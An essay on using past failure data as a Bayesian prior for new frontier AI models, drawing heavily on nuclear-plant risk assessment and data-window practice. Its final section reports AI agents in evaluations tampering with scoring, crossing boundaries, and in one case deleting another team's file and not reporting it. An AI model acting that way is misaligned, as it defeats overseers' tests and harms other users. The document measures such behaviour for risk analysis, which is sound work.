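# Can past AI failure data serve as a prior for a new frontier model?

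## Failure data as a starting estimate, and the assumption behind it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex technical system will fail and how much harm its failures will do. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and industries such as nuclear power and chemical manufacturing later adopted it (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). A PRA needs failure rates, but a new system has hardly any failures on record, so analysts usually start with an estimate based on older, similar systems and correct it as they gain experience with the new one. Whether this can work for frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, is much less clear, because developers replace them within months and their abilities, safeguards and uses all change together.

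The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) frames a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Modern assessments also analyse how uncertain the answers are, according to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels of assessment for a reactor. Level 1 estimates how often accidents will damage the reactor core, Level 2 estimates how often those accidents will release radioactivity, and Level 3 deals with the consequences.

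Core damage is too rare to count at a single plant, so analysts estimate its frequency from smaller failures that they can count, using logs of events such as power losses and generator starts. To use invented figures, suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and its backup generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that the plant will be without both sources about once in 2,000 years.

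Even those smaller records can contain too little data. If the crew tests the generator every month, it makes sixty starts in five years, and at one failure per hundred starts it will more likely than not have no failures at all. Its record would then give an estimated failure rate of zero, which is too low. Until a system has enough data of its own, analysts use generic data, which are failure counts and exposure pooled over many similar systems. Exposure is the amount of operation in which failures could have occurred, such as starts or running hours for a generator, miles for a car, or conversations for a chatbot. A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. American nuclear analysts have official compilations of such data, including Eide, Wierman and colleagues (2007), *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*.

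### From old counts to a new estimate

Generic data enter the calculation as a prior, the probability distribution that the analyst assigns to a failure rate before considering any data on the system at hand. The prior is a distribution because the analyst doesn't know the rate, and the more unsure they are, the wider it is.

For failures that turn up one at a time over some exposure, the standard recipe combines two distributions. The Poisson distribution describes the count. If the rate is λ and stays constant, the probability of seeing x failures in exposure t is

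(λt)^x · e^(−λt) / x!

The gamma distribution describes what the analyst believes about λ. Gamma(a, b) has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b, and its standard deviation is the mean divided by the square root of a, so a large a makes it narrow. To update, multiply the prior by the probability of the data. The powers of λ add and so do the exponents, which leaves λ^(a+x−1) · e^(−(b+t)λ). That is another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + x, b + t), with mean

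(a + x) / (b + t)

In effect a is a number of past failures and b is the exposure that produced them. The analyst adds the new failures to the old failures, adds the new exposure to the old exposure, and divides. (Where each trial simply succeeds or fails, as with a generator start, analysts use the closely related beta distribution instead. With rare failures the two give practically the same answer.)

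In an invented AI example, earlier models failed 50 times in 1,000,000 conversations. A failure is whatever the developer has chosen to count, such as a dangerous answer that the model should have refused. The analyst gives this record full weight, so the prior is Gamma(50, 1,000,000), with a mean of 5 failures per 100,000 conversations. The new model's true rate is 20 per 100,000, four times the prior mean, but nobody knows that. In its first 20,000 conversations it fails 4 times, exactly the number expected at its true rate. The updated distribution is Gamma(54, 1,020,000), and its mean is 54/1,020,000, or about 5.3 per 100,000.

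So the new data pointed straight at the right answer and the estimate hardly moved. Rewriting the updated mean as a weighted average makes the reason plain:

(a + x)/(b + t) = [b/(b + t)] · (a/b) + [t/(b + t)] · (x/t)

The old rate, a/b, gets a weight of 1,000,000/1,020,000, or 98 per cent, and the new model's own rate, x/t, gets the other 2 per cent. The weights depend only on exposure, not on how relevant the old conversations are to the new model, because in choosing this prior the analyst has already assumed that they are fully relevant.

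The result is also far too confident. The updated distribution puts 95 per cent of its probability between roughly 4.0 and 6.8 per 100,000, and the true rate is about twenty standard deviations above the mean. More data would eventually correct the estimate. If failures continue at the true rate, the estimate reaches 10 per 100,000, half the true rate, after 500,000 conversations and about 100 failures. It reaches 15 after 2,000,000 conversations and about 400 failures. If the failures do serious harm, this is a terrible way to correct the estimate, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

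The first batch gave some reason to suspect that the new model differs from the old ones. If the old rate still applied, the chance of four or more failures in 20,000 conversations would have been about one in fifty. But the analyst has to think of checking this separately, because the update works the same way whether or not the models differ.

Old data can still be useful. On its own, a record of 4 failures in 20,000 conversations fits any true rate from about 5 to about 51 per 100,000 (a 95 per cent interval), nearly a factor of ten. If the new model behaves like the earlier ones, using their record keeps the analyst from overreacting to a handful of events. Whether the old data help or mislead depends on that resemblance, since the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

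### What it takes to belong

Using an old failure rate for a new system relies on a judgement that statisticians call exchangeability. An analyst can treat a group of systems as exchangeable if, before seeing their data, the analyst has no reason to expect any one of them to fail more often than another. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, formally define a set of units as exchangeable with respect to some quantity if the joint probability distribution of that quantity stays the same however the units are reordered. A new unit is exchangeable with the set if the enlarged set is also exchangeable. When it is, and the original set is large, the probability that an event will happen to the new unit is the frequency with which it happened in the original set.

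The mathematics behind this is a theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. In the form given by *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), it concerns a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes that is exchangeable at every length. The probability of any particular sequence of n outcomes with S failures in it must then equal

∫ θ^S · (1 − θ)^(n−S) dF(θ)

Here θ is the long-run frequency of failure, and F, the prior, is a probability distribution over its possible values. Anyone who judges the outcomes exchangeable is therefore reasoning as if there were one fixed but unknown failure frequency and past outcomes were evidence about it. The theorem doesn't specify F, and it doesn't help us decide whether the outcomes are exchangeable.

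That decision depends on what the analyst knows. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that de Finetti meant exchangeability to express a person's information, not a physical property of the sequence. A reader's comment under Gelman's blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) gives a medical example. If someone is shown a trial from the Cochrane database, a large collection of randomised medical trials, and is told nothing else about it, then for that person it is exchangeable with every other trial in the database. If they then learn that it is a phase 2 trial, it is exchangeable only with the other phase 2 trials. The commenter calls this a choice about which information to use. That seems right, but it also means an analyst can justify treating cases as exchangeable by ignoring whatever makes the new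 one different.

The choice of which group a new case belongs to can even reverse a conclusion. Lindley and Novick imagine 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. The recovery rate was ten percentage points higher among treated patients overall, but ten points lower among treated patients of each sex. This happened because men recovered more often with or without treatment, and most of the treated patients were men. For a new patient, the treatment looks like a bad idea. Lindley and Novick then use the same numbers for a different example, in which the treatment becomes a white variety of plant rather than a black one, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes whether the plant grew tall. Now the overall figure seems the one to follow, and a farmer should plant the white variety. Since the numbers are identical in both examples, they can't determine which group the new case belongs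 to. Lindley and Novick complain that standard procedures concentrate on the data and tend to ignore how the data relate to the case the inference is about. Establishing that connection is most of the problem for a new AI model.

### Differences between members, and movement of the whole

Schools can differ from one another and still be treated as exchangeable. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne made the classic objection in 1972 that this is unrealistic because schools plainly differ. Gelman answers that Kempthorne was "completely wrong" to read "exchangeable" as "identical". An analyst can suppose that every school has its own true average, and treat those averages as exchangeable draws from a common distribution. The more the averages vary, the less the analyst pulls each estimate towards the group.

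The 50-failure example used a cruder prior, Gamma(50, 1,000,000), which treats all conversations as exchangeable regardless of model and so assumes that every model has the same failure rate. Most people would not knowingly make such a strong assumption. Suppose the million conversations came from ten earlier models, with 100,000 each, and that the 50 failures were split 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11 and 15. If the models shared one rate, chance alone would give these counts a variance of about 5, equal to their mean. Their actual variance is 24, and the excess of 19 comes from real differences between models.

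This variation among members of the group at any given time is called heterogeneity, and a wider prior can represent it. A gamma distribution with the same mean of 5 per 100,000 and a variance to match those differences is roughly Gamma(1.3, 26,000). Updating it with the new model's 4 failures in 20,000 conversations raises the mean to 5.3/46,000, or about 11.5 per 100,000. This is well below the new model's observed rate of 20 per 100,000 but more than twice the earlier estimate. The old data are the same, and the estimate is higher only because the analyst no longer treats ten different models as one.

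The calculation left out the order in which the models were released. If the ten models came out in the order listed above, with counts rising from 0 to 15, then the last two releases each raised the failure rate by a little over a third. One more increase of that size would give a rate of about 20 per 100,000. But an analyst who treats the models as exchangeable assumes that their order doesn't matter, and so must arrive at the same prior as before. That prior still has a mean of 5 and allows only about a 1 per cent chance that the next model's rate exceeds 20. If the ten models really were exchangeable, the chance of their coming out in steadily rising order would be less than one in a million.

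A population like this is nonstationary, meaning its failure rates change over time, so the old data describe something different from what runs now. Widening the prior is a poor remedy because it leaves the prior centred on the past. Failure rates can also fall with each generation, in which case the pooled data overstate the risk. Another commenter under Gelman's post illustrates the general problem with two strings of 24 ones and zeros, each containing twelve ones. The ones are scattered in one string and form a single solid block in the other. Anyone who starts by assuming exchangeability is committed to making the same prediction after either string, however odd the data look, unless they drop the model.

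Gelman replies to such worries that analysts can often model a departure from exchangeability as structure, such as a trend or a variable that separates the groups. The same commenter agrees, but adds that the analyst must know about the structure beforehand, and that some part of any statistical model must carry over from the past to the future or there is nothing to learn from. An analyst who projects the rising failure rate one step further replaces the assumption that the AI models are alike with the assumption that the next step will be like the previous ones. This may be more believable, but it rests on nine steps rather than a million conversations.

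American nuclear plants keep similar machines in service for decades, so data compilers can keep up with changes in the fleet, and analysts can assess a plant through its parts. Wisakanto and colleagues think AI differs on both counts. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this for a neural network. An AI system also keeps changing through further training, new releases and possibly its own actions, so they describe a "time-varying failure surface" instead of the fixed probability a traditional analyst would look for. For novel or very rare events, they recommend estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise figures. Their framework still accepts evidence from any earlier deployment of "comparable AI systems".

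Past failure data can serve as a starting estimate only if the new system is comparable to the old ones. A failure rate describes a deployed system, meaning the model together with its safeguards, its tools and the people who use it. The developer of a new frontier model knows a lot about how that system differs from the last one. For instance, the model can do more, the safeguards are new, and people will give it different work. The new model belongs in the same pool as earlier models only if none of these differences gives a reason to expect a different failure rate. Otherwise, the past data is useful only if earlier changes of generation allow someone to estimate how much the differences shift the rate.

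## How nuclear data compilations handle a changing fleet

American nuclear plants change too, but slowly. They shut down unexpectedly far less often than they did in the 1980s, and many of their valves, pumps and generators have become more reliable. An average over the whole record would therefore describe a worse fleet than the one now running. The compilers deal with this mainly by using a data window: they count failures from a span of recent years and drop everything earlier. (An analyst can also discount old data, giving it less weight instead of none.)

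Eide and colleagues mostly used data from 1998 to 2002 for the original 2007 compilation, because studies had found that the industry had improved since the 1980s and early 1990s. The first update, in 2012, generally covered 1998–2010, and the second, in 2016, covered 1998–2015, so the window grew from five years to 18 with the same start year. The 2020 update moved the start year and generally uses data from 2006 to 2020.

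The compilers chose the latest 15 years to reflect recent performance while keeping enough data. NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* adds that they made the change in response to industry comments. In August 2020, an owners' group for one of the two American reactor types sent the NRC a list of concerns about its reliability data, and the NRC accepted some of them a year later. Plant owners stood to benefit from dropping the early years, when performance was worse.

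The 2020 update is still the latest. According to NRC's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*, the next one is planned for around 2026, using data through 2025.

Fifteen years of data is plenty for common equipment. In the 2020 update of Eide and colleagues, motor-operated valves failed to open 190 times in 593,626 attempts. But explosive-operated valves, which are opened by a small charge, had only three failures in 674 attempts over the same period. A five-year window would probably have included at most one of them.

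### Choosing a start year

The problem is worse for initiating events, the unplanned events that force a running reactor to shut down. Some happen dozens of times a year across the fleet and others once in a decade, so analysts look for a separate baseline period for each, when its rate seems to have been roughly constant.

To find one, they need a test for trends. NRC's *ASP Trend Analysis Guidance*, which the agency wrote for a related programme on near-accidents, sets out the standard model, a Poisson regression:

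ln(λ) = α + βt

Here λ is the event rate, t is the year, α sets the level and β is the slope. The rate is multiplied by e^β each year, so a β of −0.03 means a decline of about 3 per cent a year. Software finds the values of α and β that make the observed yearly counts most probable. It then calculates a p-value, which is the probability that a fleet with a constant rate would show a trend at least as strong as the one observed by chance. Analysts conclude that there is a trend if the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value means they have not found a trend, but it does not show that the rate was constant.

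NRC's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events* (2007) describes how the compilers used such tests to pick a start year:

1. Collect the yearly event counts and operating time from 1988 to 2002.
2. List every window that ends in 2002 and lasts at least five years. There are eleven, with start years from 1988 to 1998.
3. Test each window for a trend.
4. Choose the start year that gives the weakest evidence of a trend, which means the highest p-value.

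The compilers had separate rules for very rare events. If an event occurred once or never, they used all 15 years. If it occurred only twice, both times in the first three years, they started the window at the first year without an event. They took this pattern as a sign of improvement, because two events at a constant rate would both fall in those three years with a probability of only (3/15)², or 4 per cent.

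The table compares the baselines the NRC used in 2007 with the newer ones in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023). Rates are per reactor critical year, which is 8,760 hours of one reactor running. The older baseline periods end in 2002, or in 2004 for loss of offsite power, and the newer ones end in 2020.

| Initiating event | Older start year | Events | Rate | Newer start year | Events | Rate |
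|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General transients, pressurised-water reactors | 1998 | 228 | 0.75 | 2016 | 126 | 0.43 |
| General transients, boiling-water reactors | 1997 | 149 | 0.83 | 2011 | 173 | 0.56 |
| Loss of main feedwater | 1993 | 84 | 0.096 | 2011 | 20 | 0.022 |
| Loss of offsite power | 1997 | 24 | 0.036 | 2009 | 32 | 0.029 |
| Loss of a vital AC bus | 1992 | 8 | 0.0088 | 1992 | 16 | 0.0063 |
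| Loss of a vital DC bus | 1988 | 1 | 0.0012 | 1988 | 2 | 0.0008 |

General transients are ordinary shutdowns that leave the plant able to remove heat from the reactor. They are common, and the compilers have moved their data window forward by 18 years at pressurised-water reactors. Losing a vital bus, a main distribution point for the electricity that safety equipment uses, is so rare that the compilers still use data going back to 1992 or 1988.

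Data from pressurised-water reactors show why the start year matters. At the 69 plants still running in 2007, general transients fell from 164 in fiscal year 1988 to 41 in 1998. The yearly count then varied between 32 and 68 until 2005, when it was 33. The 1998 start date falls where the steep decline ended. The average over the 15 years to 2005 was 64 a year, compared with 45 over the last five years.

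### Why the test misses real trends

The transients showed no significant trend in the 1998–2002 window, but their rate kept falling, from 0.75 in that window to 0.43 in 2016–2020, or about 3 per cent a year. With 228 events over five years, the test would detect a steady decline of that size only about one time in ten.

The reason is the uncertainty in the slope. If operating time is about the same every year and the trend is mild, the standard error of β is roughly

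√12 / (L · √N)

where L is the length of the window in years and N is the number of events in it. A slope is significant if it is about twice its standard error. With 20 events in 15 years, the standard error is about 0.05, so the rate would have to change by around 10 per cent a year before the test would usually pick it up. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3 per cent yearly decline over 15 years, analysts would need about 465 events.

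Past results fit this pattern. NRC's *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants 1988–2011* (2012) tested 16 kinds of event for a trend since 1988. Nine had a significant trend, and these had between 12 and 1,700 events each. The seven without one had between 1 and 12 events each, and some of their rates probably changed too, but with too few events to detect it. An NRC review of accident precursors (events and faults that brought a plant closer to core damage) found a significant decline for all precursors together (p = 0.01), but not for several smaller groups among them, including the more serious ones.

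Searching for a start year makes the weakness worse. Shortening the window reduces both L and N, so cutting it from 15 years to five makes the standard error about five times as large. The p-value will therefore tend to rise as the analyst drops early years, even if the rate is falling just as fast in the years that remain. A high p-value may mean that the rate is stable in the chosen period, or that too little data remains to detect a trend.

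Choi, Park and Kim (2024), in *A Study on Baseline Period for Evaluating Frequency*, had this problem with general transients at 20 Korean pressurised-water reactors. By then the American procedure had changed. Analysts now look first at the latest ten and 15 years for events with at least 20 occurrences, and keep the old start year for rarer events unless those events fail the tests. In the Korean data, both the ten-year and 15-year windows had significant trends. The 2016–2020 window had the highest p-value, 0.27, but it contained only five events, so the rate would have to fall by nearly half every year for the test to find a trend.

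The five-year window gave a mean of 0.071 events per reactor critical year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.008 to 0.186. The ten-year window had 27 events and gave a mean of 0.187, with an interval from 0.133 to 0.249. Choi and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off between being current and being precise, and they note that a cautious analyst might prefer the higher figure. The trade-off is real, but their comparison exaggerates how much precision the short window loses, because they used a method that allows for differences between plants for the five-year data and one that pools all plants for the ten-year data. Pooling the five-year data as well would have given an interval of about 0.033 to 0.14. This hardly overlaps with the ten-year interval, because the 22 events of 2011–2015 imply a rate four times as high as the five events of 2016–2020. The ten-year estimate is therefore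 more likely to be wrong about the present rate, even though it is more precise.

American compilers have used data from different periods for the same kind of event. Choi and colleagues point out that one official analysis used 2016–2020 for pressurised-water reactors, while the 2020 update of the main compilation used 2011–2020. The data for the longer period have a statistically significant downward trend (p = 0.021), and the update gives no reason for choosing that period.

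### Old data against too little data

How much does it matter if a trend slips through? Suppose a rate has been falling steadily at a yearly rate δ, and operating time has stayed the same. The rate s years ago was then e^(δs) times today's rate. Averaging over a window of W years gives a figure that exceeds today's rate by the factor

(e^(δW) − 1) / (δW)

For a 3 per cent yearly decline and a 15-year window, δW is 0.45 and the factor is (e^0.45 − 1)/0.45, or about 1.26, so the average is 26 per cent higher than the current rate. A ten-year average is 17 per cent too high, and a five-year average 8 per cent. The error grows until the next update. If that comes five years later and the decline continues, the 15-year average will by then be 47 per cent too high.

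A shorter window reduces this bias but contains fewer events, so its random error is larger. For a rate that falls by 3 per cent a year, the next table gives the typical combined error (the root mean square) as a percentage of the current rate.

| Events per year in the whole fleet, at today's rate | 5-year window | 10-year window | 15-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11% | 17% | 27% |
| 4 | 25% | 24% | 30% |
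| 0.5 | 66% | 51% | 49% |

For frequent events the short window is better, because random error is small and most of the 15-year window's error is bias. For an event that happens once every two years, the long window is better even though its data are out of date. At around four events a year the choice hardly matters. This supports the compilers' practice of using recent windows for transients and very long ones for bus failures. The long window would do worse if the decline were faster than 3 per cent.

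*Gentilly-2 Internal Initiating Events Frequencies Estimation for Level 1 PSA* (Joober, Bellil and colleagues, 2009) makes a similar compromise for a plant in Quebec. It uses the latest five years of data from Canadian plants as its generic data. If an event hadn't happened in those years, the analysts planned to go back to the date when each plant entered service, and then to foreign experience. They justify varying the window by assuming that each rate is constant, which is not quite consistent with their reason for preferring recent data, that events usually become rarer. For Gentilly-2 itself, they kept every event since 1983 to give the plant's own record more weight.

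When there are few events, projecting the fitted trend to the present can give a much worse estimate than the average. Johnson and Ma found a significant decline in loss of offsite power over 2013–2022 (p = 0.002), based on 17 events. Their fitted line falls by about 25 per cent a year and reaches 0.0038 in 2022, while the baseline average is 0.029, more than seven times as high. Extending the line to 2030 would give one event in about 2,500 reactor years, which is implausible for an event that depends on storms and the electricity grid. For the loss of a vital DC bus, which never happened in those ten years, the fitted line starts at about 3 in 10²² per year and rises twentyfold every year, which is nonsense.

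Reliability trends can also stop. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary* (Ma, 2022) reported that emergency power systems became significantly more reliable over 2011–2020. Idaho National Laboratory repeated the analysis with data through 2024 and found no significant trend over the latest ten years.

Compilers also need a way to detect when a baseline no longer holds. The NRC sets a prediction limit for each kind of event, a yearly count that the fleet should reach or exceed only 5 per cent of the time if the baseline still holds. In 2007 the baseline for transients at pressurised-water reactors implied about 47 a year, and the limit was 60. The 68 transients of fiscal year 2003 would have exceeded that limit. The newer limits can be much looser. For 2022 the baseline implied about 24 transients, and Johnson and Ma give a limit of 64, so the rate could have doubled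 without exceeding the limit. The plants had 21 transients that year. The check looks only for deterioration, so it would not flag a baseline that had become too pessimistic.

### When the surroundings change

How often a nuclear plant loses offsite power, the electricity it draws from the grid, depends partly on conditions outside the plant. From 1997 to 2002, the American fleet had eight such losses in about 537 reactor critical years. At that rate, one or two would have been expected in 2003. There were 12 that year, when a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States, then five in 2004 and none in 2005.

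Inspecting the plants' own equipment would not have predicted this from the earlier record. A single grid failure can also hit several plants at once, so treating the 12 events as independent failures makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The NRC's 2007 baseline for this event came from a separate study and ran through 2004, so it included the bad years. The baseline period also contained a strong trend (p = 0.0031), which a baseline period is supposed to avoid.

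The length of an outage also matters, because the plant depends on its own generators until power returns. Ma reports that loss of offsite power became less frequent over 2011–2020, but that the outages grew longer over 1997–2020, the period since the deregulation of the electricity market. An analyst who looked only at frequency would conclude that the hazard was shrinking. The compilers used 2006–2020 for the frequency but went back to 1997 for the durations, partly because the shorter record didn't fit the lognormal distribution in their recovery model.

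### Ageing and improvement

A failure rate can change with the calendar date or with the age of the equipment. The first kind of change includes better designs, procedures and training, which can help old and new machines alike. Ageing is wear, corrosion and fatigue, and it follows each machine's own clock. The two can be written in one equation:

ln(λ) = α + βt + γa

where a is the machine's age, β is the effect of the date and γ is the effect of age. For a machine that nobody ever replaces, a goes up by one whenever t does, so its record can reveal only the sum β + γ. Suppose pumps of any given age fail 5 per cent less often each year, while each extra year of age adds 2 per cent. The record of a fleet of unreplaced pumps will then show a decline of about 3 per cent a year.

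If owners replace pumps at a steady pace, the average age stays the same and the fleet shows the full 5 per cent improvement. If they stop replacing them, the decline in the failure rate slows to 3 per cent, although nothing has gone wrong with designs or procedures. If they replace many old pumps in one year, the rate drops once, and the drop may show up in a trend test as part of a lasting improvement. A pump's age is also harder to define after an overhaul, which renews some parts and leaves others old. Counts of all failures by calendar year combine the effects of ageing and the underlying improvement. With installation dates, analysts could separate the two by comparing pumps of different ages in the same year.

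The distinction matters for prediction because improvement can stop while wear continues. Large pipe breaks are too rare to estimate from counts, so the compilers used estimates from an expert panel, which combined service history with models of how pipes fracture. NRC's *Initiating Event Data Sheet* (2007) notes that the panel gave one set of frequencies for plants with an average of 25 years of operation and another for plants at 40 years. The compilers used the first set as the current one. Those frequencies will become outdated as the plants age, even if nobody changes anything at them.

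The mix of plants can also change. The NRC's 2007 analysis covered 103 operating reactors, and the laboratory's latest study of emergency power covers 93. If the plants that closed had more failures than average, the fleet's failure rate would fall even if no plant improved. Failure rates for similar equipment can also change in different directions. From 2011 to 2020, according to Ma, the diesel generators in plants' main emergency power systems became less likely to fail to start, while those serving one type of emergency cooling system became more likely to.

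### A wide prior that the compilers dropped

The compilation gives each failure rate as a probability distribution, which an analyst can use as a prior for a particular plant, as the early compilers intended. For some failures, they deliberately used a wide gamma distribution, the simplified constrained noninformative distribution, which kept the average rate from the data but set the shape parameter to 0.5. In effect, this prior counts as half a past failure, however many failures produced the average.

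The NRC data sheet for the loss of a vital AC bus gives both this wide version and a narrow one. The fleet had eight events in 965.8 reactor critical years. The narrow distribution is Gamma(8.5, 965.8) and the wide one is Gamma(0.5, 56.8). Both have a mean of 0.0088 per year, but the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.0045 to 0.0143 for the narrow distribution and from 0.00003 to 0.034 for the wide one. If a plant had two such events in ten years of operation, its estimate would rise slightly with the narrow prior, to 10.5/975.8, or 0.011, and about fourfold with the wide prior, to 2.5/66.8, or 0.037.

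For this event, the compilers chose the narrow distribution even in 2007 and kept the wide one for cases with less data. Later updates dropped the wide distribution altogether. According to the 2020 update of Eide and colleagues, this was because the results are mainly used in the NRC's own risk models of American plants, where very wide inputs made the final core damage frequency too uncertain. The compilers now pool the plants and use the narrow distribution unless the data show clear differences between plants, in which case the distributions still reflect those differences.

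This makes sense for a model of a typical plant. But Ma notes in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* that industry also widely uses the same figures as generic inputs for models of particular plants. The compilers warn, and O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats, that anyone who uses the distributions as priors should check that they are consistent with the plant's own data.

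### What the method depends on

Nuclear data compilations depend first on good reporting. American operators must report every significant event to the NRC, and these reports are the main source of data on initiating events, according to slides hosted by PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator. Engineers then read the reports and decide which events count. For the loss of a vital AC bus, they dropped about three quarters of the events first recorded because those events didn't fit the risk models' definition. Less complete reporting can distort the rates badly. When Joober and colleagues went through about 1,700 event records at Gentilly-2, they found only about 700 of them in the database that Canadian plants share. The missing records included 38 initiating events. For the other Canadian plants they had only the shared database, so any similar gaps in those plants' records would have made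 the generic rates too low.

Analysts also need to know the exposure, meaning how much the equipment was used. The NRC requires monthly operating reports, which give the hours each reactor ran. For components, the compilers use counts of demands and running hours from an industry database, and the laboratory's staff correct or remove suspect entries before using them. Without these counts, analysts could mistake a change in use for a change in reliability. Ma found that demands on several kinds of valve and generator rose over 2011–2020, so failures per year could have risen even if failures per demand stayed the same. The kind of exposure also matters. For relief valves, the 2020 update relies on a new study that excludes test results and counts only real demands, because these better represent how the valves perform in service.

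Designs have to stay similar enough for old failures to be relevant. A motor-operated valve in 2020 does much the same job as one did in 2006, and is often the same valve still in service.

Finally, averaging over past years works only if the failure rate changes slowly compared with the time it takes to collect enough failures. At 3 per cent a year, a 15-year average is off by about a quarter. If the rate halved every year, a five-year average would overstate the current rate about ninefold, and a one-year average would still be 44 per cent too high. If it doubled every year, a five-year average would be little more than a quarter of the current rate. No choice of start year solves this, because a window short enough to be current would contain very few failures, and a trend test on so few would probably not detect the change.

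## What changes from one AI model generation to the next

An AI failure rate can change that fast, because a new model generation usually alters several causes of failure at once. The expected number of harmful failures in a given period is the product of five factors:

H = N · s · p · a · m

N is the amount of use, for instance the number of tasks people give the system. The other four are probabilities, and each applies only to the cases left over from the one before:

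- s, that a task creates a situation that invites the failure
- p, that the model then acts badly (its tendency)
- a, that it manages to carry the bad action through (its ability)
- m, that the safeguards miss it

Here is an invented example in which the tendency halves while use and ability rise.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month (N) | 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 |
| Tasks that invite the failure (s) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
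| Tendency (p) | 10% | 5% |
| Ability (a) | 20% | 60% |
| Cases the safeguards miss (m) | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful failures a month (H) | 10 | 45 |

Harmful failures rise from 10 a month to 45, even though the new model acts badly half as often per task, because people give it three times as many tasks and it is three times as likely to succeed at whatever it tries. The developer could still truthfully advertise the lower rate of bad behaviour. Safeguards that missed 1 per cent of cases instead of 5 would reduce the failures to 9 a month.

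Counting failures per task, as generic data do, removes the effect of N. The rate per task, s · p · a · m, still rises in the example, from 1 to 1.5 per million tasks. An old rate applies to a new model only if these four probabilities stay the same or their changes happen to cancel out.

Modest uncertainty about each factor produces a lot of uncertainty about their product. Suppose each of the four typically changes by a factor of two between generations, up or down, and the changes are independent. Their logarithms add, so the typical change in the rate per task is a factor of 2^√4, or 4. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the rate will change more than fifteenfold, up or down, in about one generation in twenty. In practice the factors are not independent. When a model is more capable, people give it harder work, which tends to raise the rate, and developers add safeguards,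 which partly offset the increase.

The formula suits misconduct and misuse better than honest mistakes, which usually become rarer as models become more capable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that analysts using the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues look separately for hazards from competence and from incompetence. An analyst who pools all failures into one rate combines some that should become rarer as capability improves with others that should become more common.

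### How much the tendency varies

Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for example by running commands and editing files. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, which had to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

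The scenarios give every model the chance to cheat, so the results almost entirely reflect each model's tendency to do so. In December 2026 they ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An analyst who treated these models as exchangeable would need a prior wide enough to cover that range, which is hardly better than having no data.

Knowing the developer narrows the range of likely cheating rates somewhat, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google's models alone cover most of the range. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released on 12 November, cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon, released six days later, cheated in 8.0 per cent.

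Tendencies don't always change much between generations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the figures for five models that AISI ran 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60, or between 11 and 14 per cent. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce differences at least this large among the three almost half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview tried less often, in 9.1 and 7.8 per cent of runs. For this behaviour, a prior based on GPT-5.4 would have predicted the rates of the next two GPT models well.

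The two sets of results come from different tasks, so they don't show that cheating by OpenAI's models fell from about 13 per cent in July to about 1 per cent in December. Tasks and instructions have a large effect on cheating rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. Strict instructions, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

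AISI found no link between cheating and capability. CyberScoop reports that AISI's researchers attribute cheating to the techniques developers use in training and alignment. If they are right, an analyst can't use a new model's capability to estimate its tendency to cheat. The analyst would need to know how the developer trained the model, which outsiders seldom know in detail.

Factual guessing gives a cleaner comparison between successive models, as long as one checks the test settings. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 11 per cent for Carbon, which appeared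 four weeks later. The firm ran both models at high reasoning effort on the same version of the test.

Carbon, the newer model, answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, so it had fewer questions left to guess on. It still gave more than twice as many wrong answers, about 140 compared with about 60 on a test of 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis runs the test only once per model, but the difference is far larger than chance would explain.

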